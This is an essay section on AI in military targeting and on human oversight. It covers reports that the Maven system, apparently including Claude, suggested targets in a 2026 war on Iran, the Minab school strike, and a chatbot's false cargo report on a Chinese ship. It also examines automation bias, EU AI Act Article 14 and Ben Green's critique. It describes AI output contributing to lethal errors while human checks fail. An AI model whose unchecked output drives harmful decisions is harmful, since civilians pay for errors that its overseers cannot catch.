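Speed and harm are both currently greatest in military planning. The US military's Maven Smart System is a command-and-control and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel used Maven in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, and that Claude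 suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

If those reports are right, a language model was part of the targeting software. But the reports don't establish what approvers saw on screen. Approvers might have questioned the model in a chat window, read its summaries or received a ranked list, and the research on language front ends applies differently to each.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review can take longer than that because staff can work in parallel and can review targets before a war starts. If each review took an hour, 42 people working around the clock could do them all in a day. The pace alone therefore doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the targets properly. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have exceedingly little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes will follow. Oliverio (2026) reported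 in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September hearing in Congress said human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

#### The school in Minab

One strike on the first day hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. The United States had classified the building as a naval facility. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, says an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool was not linked to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Military staff can also run an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether they did so here.

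By late November 2026, the Pentagon had still not released its inquiry into the Minab school strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors. That claim is weaker than the headline. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

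These reports give some reason to think AI contributed to the strike, but they do not show that a language front end caused it. Maven has other parts, and nobody has published what the language model produced about this site. To establish automation bias, we would also need to know what evidence the reviewers had and whether they would have approved the same target without Maven. O'Connor mentions media reports of ignored warnings, which would be important evidence if the reviewers had seen the warnings. But a careful person working only from the old database might also have concluded that the building was a naval facility.

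The distinction affects which remedy would work. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says Palantir has upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. If the second review uses the same outdated record, it will reach the same wrong answer. A comparison with a public map would have been more likely to reveal the school, and The Decoder says such a comparison could flag anomalies for a person to examine.

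People also have to be available to examine those anomalies. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Language models had little to do with that decline, but the new software still depended on people with targeting skills.

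#### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report that spring had falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes their CNN story at length, says armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air. One source said the "entirely false" report had "almost started a war". Just before the operation, officials looked more closely and found that a special operations analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

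According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but says it is unclear from the report exactly how the analyst used AI. The analyst may have ignored contrary evidence, failed to look for it or had none. There is much better evidence that the chatbot made an error than there is for any explanation of why the analyst accepted it.

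The error also occurred before any planning began. A front end could have translated the order to intercept the ship perfectly, and the planning engine could have found an excellent route, but anyone who checked the route would have missed the problem. The officials who stopped the operation examined the report behind it and had the authority to cancel it. They apparently acted very late, so a label showing that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted someone to check sooner.

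Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their data. She said AI makes it easier for them to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. If she is right, organisations will still need to ask for the source.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, and it names automation bias. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

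- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers some conditions that an interface can't supply, but it doesn't limit the number of plans a person may approve per hour. An employer could argue that the person approving 60 plans is trained and authorised, while a regulator could reply that four minutes per plan is not adequate support.

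The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Many planning tools will fall outside Article 14 even then. The listed uses include safety components in managing road traffic or electricity supply, and systems that prioritise the dispatch of emergency services. A tool that schedules ordinary deliveries to four clinics probably doesn't qualify. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not cover a European army's version of Maven. The Act could apply to the same software's use in civilian disaster relief.

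### Can an oversight duty make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that oversight requirements can legitimise systems that should not be in use. He examined 41 policies and found that they assigned people tasks that research suggests they often can't perform. A government agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the person who reviews its output and blame that person when something goes wrong. The requirement gives the public a false sense of security and distracts from the decision to buy the system.

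Part of this criticism applies to Article 14. An employer could show every approver a slide about automation bias, record that they had read it and go on sending 60 plans per shift. The approvers would know about the bias but have no time to do anything about it.

Abolishing the duty would not give approvers more time, and it could take away their authority to refuse a plan. A better response is to replace checklist audits with ones that plant errors in plans and test whether approvers catch them. If approvers missed most of the bad plans, their employer could no longer present their signatures as a safeguard.

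Green's own proposal is close to this. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review before they adopt it. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what to do when the evidence is poor. A regulator enforcing an oversight duty might accept more training and another test, while Green would bar the agency from using the algorithm until it had shown that the oversight worked.

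Either approach needs a test under normal working conditions. An approver who catches nearly every planted error with ten minutes per plan may miss many with four, so the regulator would learn very little about busy days from a test run on a quiet one.
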